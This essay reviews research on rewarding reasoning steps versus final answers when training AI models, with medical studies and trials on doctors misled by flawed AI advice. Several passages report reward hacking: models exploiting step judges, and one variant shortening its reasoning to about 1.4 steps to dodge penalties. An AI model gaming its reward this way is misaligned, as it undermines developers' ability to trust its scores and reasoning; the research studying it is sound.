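In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained mainly with rewards for right answers. An early version, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics exam on a single try. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons:

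- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from AI models may not be good enough, and people can't label steps on the scale that training needs.
- The model in training learns to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. It finds steps that score well without being better, and retraining the judge to stop this takes more computing power.

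Human reviewers of diagnoses also have the first two problems, but the third is specific to training. Finished solutions that a judge ranks were written without regard to the judge's weaknesses, whereas a model trained against the judge gets thousands of chances to find them. This may be why the DeepSeek team still considered process reward models good at ranking answers. The team gives no figures for its failed attempts and says these failures don't prove that the approach can't work.

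Outcome rewards avoid this problem only when a simple program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, remain an open challenge. Many medical tasks also lack a reliable check. A program can compare a diagnosis with the one in the record, but it can't easily judge a treatment plan.

Researchers have since made progress on reducing the cost of labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to mark each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer is right. The model is rewarded only for the prediction, but marking the steps correctly helps it predict, so it learns to do both. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a small model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical reasoning. It beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus,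 neither of which was trained specifically for the task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a few step labels with many outcome labels. It also allows for later steps that repair earlier mistakes, and reports consistent gains over other process reward models.

Reward hacking has been harder to solve. *VeriGate* (2026) still describes process reward models as prone to bias and exploitation, and tries to add them without losing the reliability of checking answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step has the required form. Such a program could confirm that a dose is a number with a unit, but not that a shadow on an X-ray is an infection.

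### Step rewards in medicine

The best medical comparison comes from *FaithMed*, in which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to answer medical exam questions using a search tool. Another AI model judged each step against 15 criteria in five groups: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests. In two rows, the model had first learned to imitate worked answers from DeepSeek-R1.

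| Model | Reward for the answer only | Rewards for the answer and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after imitation | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, after imitation | 57.4% | 59.5% |

Step rewards helped in all four comparisons, by 6.8 and 4.7 points without imitation and by 1.1 and 2.1 points with it. Some of what they teach is probably what a model can also learn from good examples. But imitation doesn't replace them, because both models did best with step rewards and no imitation. (The paper's introduction puts the gain over answer-only training at 10.8%, but its table and abstract support an average of about 5.8 points.)

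The larger model's gain was also uneven. Its score on medical calculations rose from 39.0% to 56.5%, which accounts for more than half of its average improvement, while its score on one set of health questions fell. Calculations may benefit most because a single wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

Accuracy depended on which step received the reward. When Zhang and colleagues combined the step scores into one score for the whole response, accuracy was within about half a point of answer-only training if the model had no prior imitation training, and lower than answer-only training if it did. With a combined score, an early search could be rewarded or penalized for something that happened much later.

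In one genetics study, rewarding an AI for its steps as well as its answers improved the steps far more than the answers. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained an AI supervisor to decide how strong the evidence is that a gene causes a disease. The supervisor chooses which articles to examine and which specialised AI agents should examine them. When it was rewarded only for correct answers, its accuracy was 73.2% and its choices matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.39. Adding a reward for matching the experts' choices raised the F1 to 0.52 but accuracy only to 75.0%, which is about four more correct answers on the test set of 220 gene–disease pairs.

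*Dr. Assistant* (2026) reports a gain of similar size for a model that questions patients. Removing the reward for clinical reasoning lowered the model's score for naming the right diagnoses by 3.54%.

### Do early mistakes do the most damage?

If early mistakes make all the later steps wrong, training should concentrate on early steps. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried this with questions about medical images in *Breaking Failure Cascades*. They split each reasoning trace into sentences and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each was valid. The final answer was wrong more often when the first invalid sentence came earlier.

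This is only a correlation, and two things probably exaggerate it. First, some images are harder than others, which was also a problem in the *MedAtlas* comparison. Second, the judge knew the right answer and accepted any sentence that helped to reach it, so sentences leading to a wrong answer were more likely to fail.

Jung and colleagues then changed the penalties in GRPO. When the final answer is wrong, an invalid step *k* out of *K* has its usual penalty multiplied by

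exp(1 − (*k* − 1)/(*K* − 1))

In a trace of five steps, an invalid first step gets 2.72 times the usual penalty, an invalid third step gets 1.65 times, and an invalid last step gets the usual penalty. Valid steps in a wrong answer get a bonus instead of a penalty.

Across four models, changing the penalties in this way raised average accuracy by 0.40 to 1.10 points over ordinary GRPO. The comparison doesn't show how much step rewards add to outcome rewards, because the GRPO models apparently received step scores too. The paper includes step judging in the overhead of both methods and reports how GRPO's results changed with different step judges. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences this small could partly be chance.

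The results for individual questions give little support to the idea that early mistakes are the main problem. Across 17,052 answers, only the new method was right in 1,167 cases, and only GRPO was right in 1,024. GRPO's trace had gone wrong early in only 206 (18%) of the 1,167 cases. In 374 of the 1,167, the judge had found no invalid step in GRPO's trace.

Jung and colleagues tried other ways of penalising invalid steps on two models, and these methods did worse than adding no extra penalty. The table shows average accuracy for both models.

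| Extra penalty for invalid steps | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 26.1% | 28.7% |
| Same for every position | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Falls steadily from first step to last | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| Exponential, as in the formula | 26.8% | 29.1% |

The method in the third row also penalises early mistakes most, but it performed worse than ordinary GRPO. The exponential penalties were larger overall, so it isn't clear whether their position or their size caused the difference in results.

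A fifth version subtracted a fixed amount for each invalid step. In training, the model's reasoning shrank to an average of 1.4 steps, which left very little to penalise. This is the reward hacking that the DeepSeek team warned about. A poor judge can also do harm without reward hacking. With a step judge that couldn't see the images, GRPO lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 26.8% to 23.6%.

Penalising bad steps behind right answers didn't help here, although stepwise evaluation is supposed to catch them. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.8 points when the exponential penalties applied to right answers as well as wrong ones.

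### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI*, measured how much wrong AI advice harms doctors' reasoning. The researchers tested physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors.

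The physicians with flawed advice available averaged 73.3% on reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of each group consulted the AI. If the errors affected only those who did, the 11.6-point gap implies a gap of about 17 points among them. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports the gap as 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment, and describes it as a reduction from exposure to AI, which is misleading because both groups could use AI. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether either kind of advice was better than none.

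The study also can't show whether seeing steps helps, because it varied the correctness of the advice and not its form. ChatGPT usually gives reasons with its suggestions, so the physicians probably saw some reasoning. If so, seeing it didn't fully protect them from incorrect advice, even after training.

A follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tests a different remedy. DecenTrialz's listing describes reminders about the AI's accuracy and colour-coded signals of confidence in each case. A red signal might prompt a doctor to look again at "pneumonia", but unlike a list of steps, it wouldn't show her that the system had ignored the calf.

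Showing doctors an AI's reasoning steps could help or hinder them in catching its errors. A doctor who reads a step saying that nothing suggests a clot may remember the patient's swollen calf and reject the AI's diagnosis. But a fluent explanation may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same AI answers with and without the steps, and counting both the wrong answers they catch and the right answers they reject. The table gives invented results for an AI system that is right in 80 of 100 cases.

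| What doctors see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct decisions about the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |
| Steps that make doctors more trusting | 79 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 83 |
| Steps that make doctors more suspicious | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 82 |

In the last row, doctors catch 50% more errors but make more bad decisions overall. That might still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are missed embolisms and wrongly rejecting an answer leads only to an extra scan.

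### Do stage scores predict later performance?

Even if checking steps prevents few errors directly, stage scores could help a hospital choose a system. Suppose two systems each diagnose 72% of patients correctly, and a correct diagnosis requires both gathering the right findings and interpreting them correctly. The first system gathers the right findings 90% of the time and interprets them correctly 80% of the time. The second gathers them 80% of the time and interprets them correctly 90% of the time. In a hospital where nurses already collect all the findings, the first system would be right 80% of the time and the second 90%. The hospital could predict this difference from the stage scores but not from the systems' identical final accuracy.

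None of these studies shows that stage scores predict an AI system's performance on new cases, or with real patients, better than final accuracy does. The medical training studies used exam questions, image questions and published evidence, and didn't follow any patients. Zhang and colleagues found that step rewards improved accuracy in five of six comparisons on tests they had kept out of training. This shows that training on steps can carry over to new questions, but not that a system's step scores predict its results.

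Two of the studies suggest that such forecasts could be wrong. Lee and colleagues tested their supervisor on the work of expert panels that had not contributed to its training. The version trained only on answers followed the experts' process poorly, but it was nearly as accurate in these unfamiliar specialties as the version that followed the process better.

The scores from Zhang and colleagues show a larger mismatch. The middle column averages the five groups of criteria.

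| Model | Average process score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.3 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 4B with step rewards | 50.7 | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B with step rewards | 47.4 | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 35.1 | 52.5% |

A hospital that judged models by their process scores would rate the first two as nearly equal, although one is right far more often. It would also prefer the third model to the fourth, even though the fourth is more accurate. This is probably because two of the models had trained on the criteria used to score them. They learned to satisfy the criteria faster than they learned medicine, so their scores mean something different from those of models that never trained on the criteria.

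Stage scores may predict performance better when developers haven't trained their systems on them. Scores on key-features problems, which cover only critical decisions, predict human candidates' later performance. A hospital group could run a similar study of AI by scoring a dozen systems on old cases, both by stage and by final answer. It could then check which scores better predicted the systems' accuracy on the next year's patients.
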